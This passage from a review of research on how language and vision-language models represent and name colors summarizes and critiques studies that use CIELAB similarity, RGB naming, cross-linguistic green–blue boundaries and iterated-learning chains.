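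Models can also make some judgments of this sort from text alone. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked blind people, sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colors manufactured objects were likely to have. All three gave higher numbers for objects that benefit from being colorful, such as a book of fairy tales, than for others, such as an instruction manual. Individual blind participants' answers correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average. GPT-4's answers correlated with those of individual participants, blind or sighted, at 0.50 on average.

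Knowing a color word involves knowing both how it relates to other color words and which things it describes. Marmor drew this distinction, which also applies to models. Her blind students had learned the relations, but if they had suddenly gained sight, they still could not have pointed to the green things in the room.

### Eighteen English color words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, the founding study of color in language models, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) asked whether models without grounding arrange color words the way CIELAB, the color space based on perceived differences, arranges the colors. Grounding is a connection between words and the things they refer to, for example through sight.

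Abdou and colleagues took their human data from the Color Lexicon of American English, in which 51 people gave one-word names to the 330 Munsell chips, using 122 different words. They kept the 18 most common words, which included the basic color terms and others such as "turquoise", "maroon" and "lavender". They located each word in CIELAB by averaging the coordinates of the chips that people had given that name.

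They tested three models that were in wide use at the time, in their large versions. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words in a text, and ELECTRA learns by detecting words that another program has replaced. Each passes a text through a series of layers, or processing stages, and every layer has its own embedding of each word. The researchers obtained embeddings for the color words in three ways:

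- They gave the model the color word alone.
- They gave it sentences containing the word, taken at random from the web, and averaged the results.
- They gave it sentences made from three templates, which described an object as having the color, mentioned someone who has an object of that color, or said where such an object was. The objects were things that plausibly come in many colors, such as skirts and fans. Each color word appeared in the same 366 sentences, so differences between the embeddings could not come from differences in the sentences.

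### Comparing two rankings of distance

The first test measures representational similarity, which is high when two systems rank the same pairs of items in a similar order from close to far apart. Take three invented colors, mip, tav and zon, and suppose that their distances in perception and in three imaginary models are as follows:

| Pair | Perception | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
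| mip and tav | 10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| tav and zon | 30 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| mip and zon | 38 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Score (Kendall's τ) | | 1 | 0.33 | −1 |

Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the distances, so the difference in units doesn't matter. Two rows count as an agreement if the same row has the larger distance in both systems. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. Model A matches perception on all three pairs and scores 1. Model B matches on two and scores (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Model C reverses all three and scores −1.

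Model A scores perfectly despite a large difference from perception. In perception, tav is three times as far from zon as from mip, but in Model A it is almost halfway between them. Models A and B have nearly the same distances but very different scores. With only three pairs, a random order has a one-in-six chance of scoring 1. Eighteen words form 153 pairs, so a high score by luck is much less likely, but τ still doesn't measure how large the distances are.

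Abdou and colleagues measured the similarity of two embeddings by their correlation. For two colors at distance *d* in CIELAB, they used this formula:

similarity = exp(−0.001 × d²)

At a distance of 10 the similarity is about 0.90, and at 50 it is about 0.08. The formula reflects the idea that once two colors are far enough apart to look different, moving them further apart hardly matters. But it doesn't change which of two pairs is more similar, so it barely affects a score that depends only on the order of the pairs.

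### Scores and controls

The second test asks whether a simple calculation can turn the embeddings into color coordinates. For each chip, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the words people had used for it, giving more weight to the more common answers. They then looked for a linear map, a table of weights *W* that converts the embeddings *X* into the CIELAB coordinates *Y*, by minimizing this quantity:

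‖XW − Y‖² + α‖W‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the predicted coordinates. The second penalizes large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers fitted the map on part of the data and tested it on the rest, in six rounds. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the coordinates among the chips and fitted the map again. The score is the share of variance that the real map explains minus the share that the map fitted to shuffled coordinates explains.

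These are the scores with the template sentences, along with two simpler methods, fastText and a count of which words occur near each color word:

| Method | Similarity, best layer | Similarity, average of layers | Linear map, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| fastText (no layers) | 0.23 | | 0.72 |
| Word counts (no layers) | 0.11 to 0.17 | | 0.70 to 0.72 |

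Most layers had a similarity score significantly above zero when the words appeared in sentences, and the effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the positions of the colors. But the agreement is modest, since a τ of 0.24 means that the model and CIELAB agree on about 62 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent by chance. The highest score, 0.33, came from one layer of RoBERTa given the color words alone, but the average across its layers in that condition was only 0.02. FastText did about as well as the much larger models, so a good part of the structure must be available from fairly simple statistics of text.

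The linear map is weaker evidence, even though its result looks far more impressive. The test held out chips rather than words, so the training data usually included other chips with the same names. Each embedding has about a thousand numbers, so a linear map could send 18 words to almost any 18 points even if the embeddings were random. The shuffled comparison does not rule this out, because shuffling scatters the chips that share a name across color space, and no map from words to colors could then work well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which compares how language and vision models represent the world, avoids a linear map in its test of 20 color words because such a map distorts distances and easily overfits.

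Warm colors also matched CIELAB better than cool ones on average, and the linear map did worst on chips that most people called green or blue. Abdou and colleagues connected this to research finding that people communicate warm colors more efficiently than cool ones, a difference that *Semantic Context Matters* (2026) links to the colors of the objects that people notice and talk about. Text probably provides clearer evidence about colors that people name consistently. Color words that occur mainly in set phrases (as "black" does in "black market") tended to fit less well, while those that often modify a noun tended to fit better.

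The similarity scores came mostly from broad groupings of colors. In both BERT and CIELAB, the words closest to "violet" included "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and the most distant included "olive" and "gray". Within such groups, BERT and CIELAB did not consistently rank the words in the same order. The models therefore learned a coarse color structure from text, which was poorest for greens and blues, where languages often differ in how many color words they have.

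### Naming color codes from a few examples

If a model already represents how color words relate, a few examples should be enough to connect the whole vocabulary to actual colors. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this with four versions of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3. They described colors by RGB codes, three numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue light. A prompt listed 63 codes with their English names. Six were primary and secondary colors, and the other 57 came from one part of the color space, such as the area around red. The model then had to name a code from elsewhere in the space.

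Web pages contain many tables of color codes, so a model could answer from memory. To test this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole color space, which gave every name a new code but preserved the distances between colors. In another version they assigned the names to codes at random. GPT-3's first answer was right 23 percent of the time with the original codes, 21 percent with the rotated codes and 11 percent with the random ones. No version of GPT-2 got above 11 percent in any condition. GPT-3's wrong answers were often close, such as "wine" for dark red. On average its answers were 96 units from the correct color, compared with 175 for color names picked at random.

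The success with rotated codes is strong evidence against memory as the explanation, but the scoring was generous. An answer counted as right if it contained any part of the correct name, so "blue" was accepted for "navy blue". A model could earn some of these points by repeating the name of the listed code with the closest numbers, which would work equally well after a rotation. When Patel and Pavlick required an exact match, the scores fell but the pattern stayed the same.

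### Subjective and abstract descriptions

Single words like "red" are the easiest case. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023) collected 953,522 colors from a website where anyone can name a color, with English descriptions ranging from "red pine brown" to "mysterious skyscape". They scored each description for how concrete and how subjective its words were, then tested BERT, RoBERTa and T5 with methods that included the linear map and the similarity test.

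The fit between embeddings and colors was generally low and became worse as the descriptions became more subjective. It also depended on the subject matter. In a sample of yellows, descriptions related to the sun scored 0.81 and those related to bananas 0.74, but sun, banana and taxi descriptions together scored only 0.45.

The models did better in a second experiment. They saw pairs of descriptions joined by a comparative, such as "darker than", and then had to choose the missing comparative for a new pair from 81 options. With more than ten examples, they ranked the right one at or near the top, and they performed about equally well on subjective and objective descriptions.

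Loyola and colleagues conclude that models may need grounding to handle subjective and abstract descriptions. The first experiment supports this only weakly, because they did not test people on the same descriptions. "Mysterious skyscape" is one website user's name for one color, and another English speaker might well imagine a different color. The low scores could reflect the lack of shared usage among people as much as a model's lack of sight.

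### Distances without boundaries

Even perfect scores on these tests would not show which color categories a model has. *Cheaper Spaces*, by Moullec and Douven, describes an approach many researchers use, which represents concepts such as green as regions in a similarity space. The distance between two items in the space represents how different they are, but the distances don't determine the regions. CIELAB, for example, is continuous and contains no line between green and blue, which English speakers draw when they use the two words.

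One language might have one word for the invented colors mip and tav and another for zon. A second might separate mip from the other two, and a third might use one word for all three. Each vocabulary is compatible with the distances in the table, so we can't tell from Model A's perfect score which language it learned. Distances do make some categories unlikely, such as one that covers mip and zon but not tav. But like Quine's innate sense of similarity, they aren't enough to determine whether a word means green or green-or-blue.

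A researcher could derive boundaries from a model's map by assigning every shade to the nearest color word. With English words, the result would probably resemble the English categories, but the researcher would have introduced those categories by choosing the words. Abdou and colleagues started with 18 words that Americans use and located each one by averaging the chips Americans apply it to. Averaging also hides the size of each category, as it did in Kay and Regier's analysis.

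The choice of language also matters because the similarity test can compare two colors only if there is a word for each. English has "green" and "blue", so the test can measure the distance between them, but Vietnamese "xanh" covers both colors and gives the test a single point somewhere between the two. Phrases such as "leaf xanh" would restore the pair, but the researcher would have to know to ask for them. These experiments on models used only English color words, so the results can't show whether a model would keep green and blue apart when it works in a language that uses one word for both.

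To find a model's color categories, researchers have to ask it to name many shades and see where the name changes and how abruptly. Human boundaries are gradual. *Semantic Context Matters* describes areas of color space where speakers strongly agree on a name, separated by zones of low agreement. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) applies a similar standard to models that process images. It compares them with a graded model of human color categories because comparing distances between colors doesn't test for these gradations.

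People can also know a category without using it to group things. Most of the blind participants in a study by Connolly and colleagues could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables. But *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that they did not use color when the researchers asked them to sort the fruits and vegetables into groups.

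## The same colors named in different languages

Researchers have used the 330 chips of the World Color Survey to find where a model separates green from blue. They present the chips one at a time, as images or as numbers, and record the name the model gives each one. Then they repeat the task in another language to see whether the boundary moves.

### One network trained on two languages

Monroe, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Bilingual Pragmatic Color References*, trained a small neural network to describe colors in both English and Mandarin Chinese. Its training data came from a game in which two players saw the same three colors, and one described a target color so that the other could pick it out. The researchers collected 5,774 messages in Chinese and had about ten times as many in English from an earlier study. The network received the colors as input, so it could connect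 words with colors directly, which a model trained only on text cannot do. Another input, either 0 or 1, set the language of the description.

For comparison, they trained one network on only the English messages and another on only the Chinese ones. They showed the survey's chips to all three networks and recorded each network's most likely description of each chip. Every color in the game had the same lightness, so they had to replace each chip with the nearest color from the game and leave out black and white.

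The Chinese-only network had no common word for orange or pink. It labeled orange shades "huangse" (yellow) and pink ones "hong" (red), while the English-only network had a clear region for each. The bilingual network kept most of these differences between Chinese and English instead of averaging the two vocabularies. But in Chinese it used "chengse" (orange) for some chips, and its "huangse" and "lüse" (green) covered a narrower range than in the Chinese-only network. English green is narrower than Chinese "lüse", so the change was toward English. A smaller effect went the other way, since the English-only network labeled a few chips "teal" and the bilingual one did not.

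What English speakers wrote about green therefore seems to have partly determined which shades this network called "lüse". The English messages contained no Chinese words, so the network can't have learned "chengse" from them. They could only have made "chengse" more likely than "huangse" for certain shades. The difference between the networks could also have arisen because a network with many more examples gets better at telling orange from yellow in any language, or because the two had different training settings. Many of the Chinese-speaking players probably knew English, since the recruitment site accepted only workers in the United States. This can't explain the difference, though, because both networks learned from the same Chinese messages.

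Sharing a network mainly helped Chinese, which had less data. Monroe and colleagues used each network to identify which of the three colors a human message described. Adding English raised accuracy on Chinese messages from 67.75 to 72.89 percent, while adding Chinese lowered accuracy on English messages from 83.06 to 81.43 percent. The Chinese color categories also changed more than the English ones.

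### Similarity ratings from color codes

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It described colors by hex codes, the six-character RGB codes used on web pages, such as FF0000 for pure red.

They first compared the models' similarity ratings with those from a 1954 study in which people had judged 14 colors, which form 91 pairs. Each prompt gave three pairs with their human ratings as examples, followed by a new pair for the model to rate from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.84 for GPT-4 and above 0.6 for the other models. In an earlier version of the paper, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had reported 0.89 for GPT-4. When they turned GPT-4's ratings into a map, the colors formed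 the color wheel. These correlations measure how closely two sets of ratings fit a straight line, so they are not comparable with the much lower Kendall's τ scores in the study by Abdou and colleagues, because τ measures agreement in rank.

GPT-4 could have remembered the well-known 1954 results. The researchers collected new human data for musical pitch and for consonants, where memory could not help, and GPT-4's correlations there were 0.92 and 0.57. It could also have done arithmetic on the digits of the color codes. To check this, the researchers replaced the codes with color names such as "azure" and "amber", and the correlation fell only to 0.79. With images of the colors, it was 0.77. With lists of words that 17 British participants had associated with each color, it was still 0.53.

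*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* applied a harder test. Its method matches colors between two sets of similarities using only the pattern of similarities, without information about which color is which. It correctly matched 91.4 percent of colors between GPT-4 and people, but only 11.8 percent between GPT-3.5 and people. Distances in CIELAB correlated with people's judgments at 0.71, yet only 4.3 percent of the colors matched, so two sets of similarities can correlate fairly well and still have rather different structures.

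Models do less well at matching the words people associate with colors. Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024), in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*, asked several GPT models, in Japanese, which of ten words went best with a color. The best model, GPT-4o with images, picked the most common answer among more than 10,000 Japanese participants about half the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

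### Fifteen color names in English and Russian

Marjieh and colleagues then studied color naming. They recruited 103 native English speakers in the United Kingdom and 51 native Russian speakers, who saw the survey's chips on their own screens and chose a name for each from a list of 15. The models received the chips' hex codes and the same lists, with the whole prompt in English or Russian, and named each chip ten times. The most frequent choice counted as the chip's name.

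The researchers compared naming maps using the adjusted Rand index, which depends only on how the chips are grouped, whatever the groups are called. It is based on the share of chip pairs for which two maps agree on whether the chips belong together. Suppose one map divides six chips into two greens, two blues and two reds, while another has a green-or-blue term for the first four and "red" for the last two. The maps agree on 11 of the 15 pairs, or 73 percent. Random maps with the same group sizes would agree on 52 percent on average, so the index is (0.73 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.44. Identical maps score 1, and maps that agree no more often than chance score 0.

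These are the scores for each model against people who speak the language of the prompt:

| Model | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

GPT-4 came closest to people in both languages, but it agreed with them much less than people agreed with each other. The English speakers' map scored 0.73 and 0.75 against two maps that other researchers had made with Americans in a laboratory.

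The main interest of the Russian test lies in the two blues, "siniy" and "goluboy". GPT-4 used both, and it also divided purple in two as the Russian participants did. The table gives the number of chips for which each word was the most frequent choice, along with the English word that GPT-4 overused most conspicuously:

| Word | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| siniy (dark blue) | 29 | 18 |
| goluboy (light blue) | 26 | 33 |
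| fioletovyy (violet) | 32 | 27 |
| lilovyy (lilac) | 18 | 20 |
| turquoise | 15 | 46 |

People used the two Russian words for blue for 55 chips and GPT-4 used them for 51, so GPT-4's blue region was about the right size. GPT-4 probably put the line between the two blues too far toward the dark end, since it used "siniy" for fewer chips than people did and "goluboy" for more. It made a larger error with turquoise, which it used for three times as many chips as people did, at the expense of neighboring colors.

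### Where the two blues came from

The researchers got the 15 names in each list by asking GPT-4, in that language, to name 15 basic colors. Its Russian list included both "siniy" and "goluboy", so every person and model that took the Russian test was given two words for blue. The experiment therefore tested only where the models placed the boundary between them.

The list is itself some evidence, because nobody had prompted GPT-4 to include two blues. It also overlapped with the answers people gave when the researchers asked their Russian participants to name basic colors freely. The 15 most frequent answers came to 12 different words once spelling variants were merged, and all 12 were on GPT-4's list. "Siniy" and "goluboy" were among them, but "lilovyy" was not. People may therefore have divided purple as GPT-4 did partly because "lilovyy" was on the list they were given.

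The role of vision is also uncertain. GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so its map can't show how much a model can learn from text alone. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were trained only on text, and GPT-3.5 still separated light from dark blue in Russian. In the similarity experiment, GPT-4's advantage over the other models was no larger for color than for pitch, where images would be of little use. Text is probably the main source of GPT-4's color knowledge, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

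The kind of text a model learns from also matters. When Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes, its similarity ratings held up but its color naming got worse. They suggest that it learned to name colors largely from web documents, where hex codes are common. If so, its boundary between "siniy" and "goluboy" may partly reflect how writers of Russian web pages label color codes, which may differ from how most Russian speakers name the colors they see.

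There are two possible explanations for why a model's color names change with the language of the prompt. The language may alter how the model represents the colors, or the model may have one representation and attach different names to it. In 2023, Marjieh and colleagues took their results to support the view that language can reshape perception, citing the experiment on Russian blues by Winawer and colleagues. The 2024 version leaves both explanations open. That is the better reading, since a naming task records only the names, and later experiments have cast doubt on the effect in humans.

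### Free naming in 22 languages

In *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception using Multilingual Online Recruitment*, Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) let people and models choose their own color words instead of picking from a list. They recruited 2,280 people online, each a native speaker of one of 22 languages, and each person named 50 of the 330 chips. The instructions were to use one common word and no compounds. GPT-4 received the same instructions in each language, with each color given as a hex code, and named every chip 50 times. GPT-4V, which accepts images, saw each chip as a colored square and named it once.

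Without a list, Russian speakers still divided blue evenly between "siniy" and "goluboy", with 30 chips each. "Lilovyy" was the most frequent name for only one chip, down from 18 when GPT-4's list included it. So much of the division of purple depends on the list, but the division of blue does not.

The human maps also provide a comparison for GPT-4's earlier scores. On the adjusted Rand index, the Dutch speakers' map scored 0.70 against the English speakers' map, the Italian 0.59, the Russian 0.55 and the Japanese 0.42. GPT-4's English map had scored 0.59 against English speakers. The tasks were not identical, but by this measure GPT-4's English map differed from the English speakers' map about as much as the Italian speakers' map did.

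GPT-4 usually used more color words than people, and rarer ones. In English it used "peach", "bronze", "olive" and "burgundy" where people used basic terms. Niedermann and colleagues suggest this is because it learned mainly from written text and hasn't learned which words suit everyday conversation. GPT-4V also used more words than people when it was shown the colors, so hex codes can't be the whole reason. GPT-4 tended to use fewer words in languages where people did too, but the correlation was only 0.39, which with 25 groups of participants is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

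The counts for green and blue vary more between languages than any overall score suggests. These are the main words for that region in three of the languages, with the number of chips for which each was the most frequent answer:

| Language | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| German | grün (green) 87, blau (blue) 71 | türkis (turquoise) 55, blau 42, grün 38 |
| Arabic | akhdar (green) 84, azraq (blue) 46 | akhdar 36, azraq 32, turkwaz (turquoise) 27 |
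| Vietnamese | xanh (green or blue) 148 | xanh 140, luc (green) 5 |

In German, GPT-4 used "türkis" for more chips than any other word, although it was not the most frequent human answer for any chip. The same pattern appeared in Arabic on a smaller scale, and in English in the test with fixed lists. A turquoise category that people barely use turned up in all three languages. The counts fit two explanations. The category may have spread from one language's text to the others, much as English seems to have affected the Chinese categories in Monroe's network, or each language's web pages may contain similar color tables.

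Vietnamese is the most important case because "xanh" covers both green and blue. Vietnamese speakers used it for 148 of the 330 chips, and GPT-4 used it for 140. The two groups of English speakers in the study used "green" for 81 and 87 chips and "blue" for 90 and 75. Given the same codes, GPT-4 put several category boundaries in the green-blue region in English and German but almost none in Vietnamese, where it also had no turquoise category. At least for naming, GPT-4's categories changed with the language of the prompt, and in Vietnamese they were close to those of Vietnamese speakers.

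The instructions made this result more likely. The prompt asked for a single word, and the researchers discarded answers containing spaces, so a model that would otherwise have answered "leaf xanh" had to shorten it to "xanh". People worked under the same rule, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that either group ignores the difference between green and blue. GPT-4 could have marked the difference with the single word "luc", which means only green, but it settled on that word for just five chips.

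### Shared vocabularies and missing words

The GPT models all come from one company, so their results may not hold for other companies' models. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) tested six smaller models from different developers, all of which accept images as well as text. They showed each model 957 plain colored squares and collected 100 answers per square. The models could answer with a phrase such as "light blue".

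In English, all six models shared 21 color terms, including the basic ones and others such as "teal", "lavender" and "coral", which together made up 67.7 percent of all answers. Outside this core the models varied a good deal. One called a wide range of shades just "blue", while another divided the same range into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". All six did best with typical colors. On 111 chips that are clear examples of basic English terms, they agreed with human data 83 to 100 percent of the time. On all 330 chips, they agreed with computer models of human naming 64 to 83 percent of the time. Errors are therefore more common near the edges of categories, where languages differ.

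The researchers translated the prompt into nine other languages and again counted the terms that all the models shared. They found 22 in Chinese, 13 in Spanish, 9 in German, 8 in Russian, 7 each in Italian and Portuguese, and 6 each in French, Japanese and Korean. Because even closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese had quite different totals, the researchers attributed the differences to training data, which favors English and Chinese, rather than to the languages themselves.

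The imbalance is plausible, but a count of shared terms is a poor measure of its size. A term counts only if every model uses it, so a single model that is weak in French can remove most of the French vocabulary. The shared French list has no "vert" (green) or "jaune" (yellow), and the Italian list has no "verde" (green), even though the models mentioned green more often than any other color in both languages. Most of the models evidently used these words, but each word was missing from at least one model's output. Gomez-Villa and colleagues acknowledge that the totals depend on which models they include.

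French and Korean have a great deal of text online. If models of this size already have trouble with them, they are likely to do worse in languages with little writing, including those of the World Color Survey. In such a language, a model might use translated English categories or have no usable color words at all. This is a prediction, since the study didn't include any such language.

Another experiment on what these models take from text compared four versions of a model called InternVL, which had the same image-processing part but language parts of different sizes. Answers from the common core made up 73 percent of the total in the smallest version, 60 percent in the second largest and 79 percent in the largest. "Brown" made up 10 percent of answers in the smallest version and 3 percent in the second largest. Since the images and image processing were the same, the differences in naming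 came from the language part.

### Color words as links between languages

People also use color words to connect one piece of information with another. *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. The model sees a picture of two colored objects, such as a yellow cone and a blue cube. A text in one language states which item is in the yellow object and which is in the blue one. A question in the same language or another one asks what is in the cone. To answer, the model has to find the cone's color in the picture and look up that color in the text.

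When the text and question were both in English, the model was right 99.5 percent of the time. When the text was in Chinese and the question in Arabic, it was right 90 percent of the time, and its preference for the right answer over the wrong one was about half as strong. Performance dropped very little for pairs of related languages, such as English and Dutch.

The experiment shows that a model can lose track of a link made through a color word when the language changes, even when the color words translate straightforwardly. The loss may not be about color, though, because the Arabic prompts took up 27.6 percent more tokens, and 12 percent of those prompts were too long and had their endings cut off. The experiment also doesn't test color categories, since it used six distinct colors (red, blue, green, yellow, cyan and purple) and no borderline shades.

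### One best example for every language

In *Colour in Translation*, Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to translate color words and then give the RGB code of the best example of each translation. For comparison, they had collected 70,052 names for 600 color samples from speakers of American English, British English, French, Greek and Himba, the language of the southern African herders whom Roberson and colleagues studied. From these names, they calculated that naming every color takes at least 47 words in American English, 32 in both British English and Greek, 27 in French and 7 in Himba.

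The Himba word "burou" corresponds to nine American English terms, including "navy blue", "sky blue", "teal" and "turquoise". In these data it doesn't cover all greens and blues, since Himba also has a separate word, "grine". Greek, like Russian, has two basic words for blue, "ble" for dark shades and "galazio" for light ones.

Claude mostly gave the same color code for corresponding words in different languages. Its best example of Greek "ble", French "bleu" and English "blue" was always pure screen blue, with no red or green. Speakers of these languages choose different best examples. In a color space where a difference above 10 counts as very large, Claude's examples differed from people's by an average of 16.9 for American English, 19.3 for British English, 16.9 for French, 18.6 for Greek and 28.1 for Himba. Claude declined to translate from Himba but readily supplied codes for Himba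 words when translating into the language.

Mylonas and colleagues conclude that Claude applies universal color categories to every language. The uniform codes support this, but the size of the errors is weaker evidence, because the errors were nearly as large in English as in Greek. Pure blue is the obvious answer to a request for an RGB code for blue, but it may not be the shade most people would pick. The requests were also in English except for the color words. And a best example, like an average position, doesn't show where a category ends, so Claude might have divided the chips differently if asked to name them in Greek.

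The 2024 test of GPT-4 in Vietnamese is therefore still the only clear test of a large language model on a word that covers both green and blue. Imel and Zaslavsky's test of 39 models used English names. There appears to be no published test in which models released in 2026 name the World Color Survey's chips in several languages, and none in any of the unwritten languages for which the survey recorded a word for green or blue.

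## Thirty-nine models and invented color words

When GPT-4 called a chip "xanh" or "goluboy", it used a word from the Vietnamese or Russian text it was trained on, so it may have copied the category along with the word. Researchers have to remove familiar words to test whether a model is biased toward some color categories over others. Imel and Zaslavsky first used English words to see which models could name colors at all, then removed the familiar words in a second experiment.

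### Naming colors in English

They tested 39 models from six families: Google's Gemini and Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 2, and OpenAI's much older GPT-2. None is newer than 2025. Many came in both a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training on requests and suitable answers.

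Each prompt gave a chip's color as three numbers between 0 and 1, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The model had to name the color using one of 14 words listed in the prompt: the eleven basic English terms plus "peach", "lavender" and "maroon". The researchers presented one chip at a time, in random order and without the model's earlier answers. Nearly all the open models failed to produce a usable word when they could answer freely, so the researchers used the probabilities that these models gave to the 14 words as continuations of the prompt.

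They scored each naming system in two ways. The first score, efficiency loss, is the distance from the best possible system under the Information Bottleneck:

ε = the minimum over β of (F − F*) / β

F is the system's score on the trade-off between complexity and accuracy, and F* is the lowest score any system can reach at that β. Dividing their difference by β gives the system's shortfall in bits of accuracy.

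The second score, alignment, measures how much information two naming maps share:

alignment = I(A; B) / max(H(A), H(B))

H is the average number of bits needed to specify a chip's category on a map, and I is the number of bits that a chip's category on one map gives about its category on the other. In the earlier example of six chips, the map with two greens, two blues and two reds has an H of 1.58 bits, and the map with four green-or-blue chips and two reds has an H of 0.92. A chip's category on the first map determines its category on the second, so the maps share 0.92 bits. Their alignment is 0.92 / 1.58, or 0.58, compared with 1 for identical maps.

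Agreement with English varied widely across the models. Gemini 2.0 and the largest instruction-tuned Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came close to the English speakers' map, though no model matched it fully. Many base models and some of the smaller tuned ones produced maps without coherent categories, and the models' systems were often less complex than the English one. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally did better, with exceptions such as the tuned Llama 3.3, which fell short of English despite its 70 billion parameters. Showing the colors as images helped the smaller models that accept images but not the larger ones, some of which did worse. Nearly all of these models were trained on enormous amounts of English, so training on a language is evidently not enough to make a model apply that language's color categories to colors given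 as numbers.

Two models grouped the chips more like Mayoruna, an Amazonian language in the World Color Survey, than like English. They were the tuned Olmo 2 with 32 billion parameters and, when given images, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion. Their training data can have included hardly any Mayoruna text, so they are unlikely to have learned these categories from Mayoruna speakers. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may still have human-like color categories. Another possible explanation is that the models blur some English distinctions. This could make them resemble another language without having learned from it, because many categories in the survey's languages are roughly unions of English ones, according to an analysis that Kay and Cook review.

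### Olmo 2 during training

Imel and Zaslavsky gave the naming task to published checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 base model, which are copies saved at different points in its training. They wrote "rgb=" before the numbers because they had found that this hint could improve the answers. During the first stage of training, on up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), agreement with English rose only slightly, toward the end. It then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of the second stage.

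They call the second stage instruction tuning and connect the jump with the advantage of tuned models in the main experiment. That name is only partly right. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the developers' technical report, calls the stage mid-training and describes instruction tuning as a separate, later process. The main pool for mid-training held about 833 billion tokens. Selected web pages made up 752 billion of these, and instruction data only 17 billion, or 2 percent. The rest was academic papers, encyclopedia text, and Stack Exchange questions and answers. The developers also added a smaller collection of mathematics. The model may have seen a larger share of instruction data than this, because the samples drawn for training need not have had the same proportions.

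The jump came within 1,000 steps, which at Olmo 2's batch size cover about 8.4 billion tokens, or 0.14 percent of the text the model had already been trained on. So little text is unlikely to have taught it where English speakers divide green from blue. More likely, it had already learned most of this from the web, and the new text trained it to apply this knowledge when answering a question. Mid-training also gradually reduces the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, and this can improve performance by itself. But after 1,000 steps the rate had fallen by less than a tenth, so the change of text is the likelier cause.

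Research on OLMo-7B, another model in the series, fits this explanation. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined its internal representations of everyday categories, such as furniture and birds, at 57 checkpoints and found that conceptual structure formed rapidly at the start of training. They did not study colors, and their model was much smaller, but their result shows that a model can have categories well before anyone could find them by asking it questions.

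A model's color categories would then come mostly from the text of its first training stage, and later training would affect how clearly its answers show them. Later training might also favor one language's categories over another's, particularly if most of the sample answers are in English. The Olmo 2 experiment can't test this, because its prompts and standard of comparison were in English.

### How a chain of learners reveals a bias

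The second experiment used iterated learning, in which one learner's answers become the next learner's examples. Each learner sees only part of the previous system and has to fill in the rest. Even a slight tendency among learners to fill the gaps in a particular way can add up over the generations.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and every learner begins by giving A a probability of 80 percent. The learner hears one example, which points to the teacher's language three times out of four. It updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule and then adopts a language at random in proportion to them. If the first teacher speaks B, the first learner has a 66 percent chance of adopting A. The chance is 78 percent for the second learner and 80 percent for the third, and it stays there. A chain that starts with A also settles at 80 percent, so after a few generations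 the outcome depends only on the probabilities the learners began with.

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that this holds in general for learners who reason this way and start with the same probabilities. Neither people nor language models fit this description exactly, so a chain shows their biases only roughly.

Imel and Zaslavsky set out to repeat a human experiment reported in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013). Xu and colleagues recruited 399 people in Berkeley, California, and ran 30 chains of 13 generations. Each participant saw examples of colors with made-up names, with six times as many colors as names, and then used those names to label all 330 chips. The next participant learned from a random selection of these answers. Each chain used between two and six words, and 20 chains began with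 a completely random assignment of words to chips.

The random systems quickly became orderly. From the fourth generation on, their average distance from the World Color Survey languages did not differ significantly from the average distance between those languages. Chains with three words produced a dark, a light and a red category, according to *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, and this is the usual pattern in languages with three color terms.

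The participants all spoke English, so they could have been reproducing English categories under new names. To check, Xu and colleagues asked nine other English speakers to name the chips with six English words. These nine agreed with one another much more than with the final systems of the chains. The participants had therefore not just relabeled those six English categories, though English may still have influenced them in subtler ways. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a full test would need speakers of many languages.

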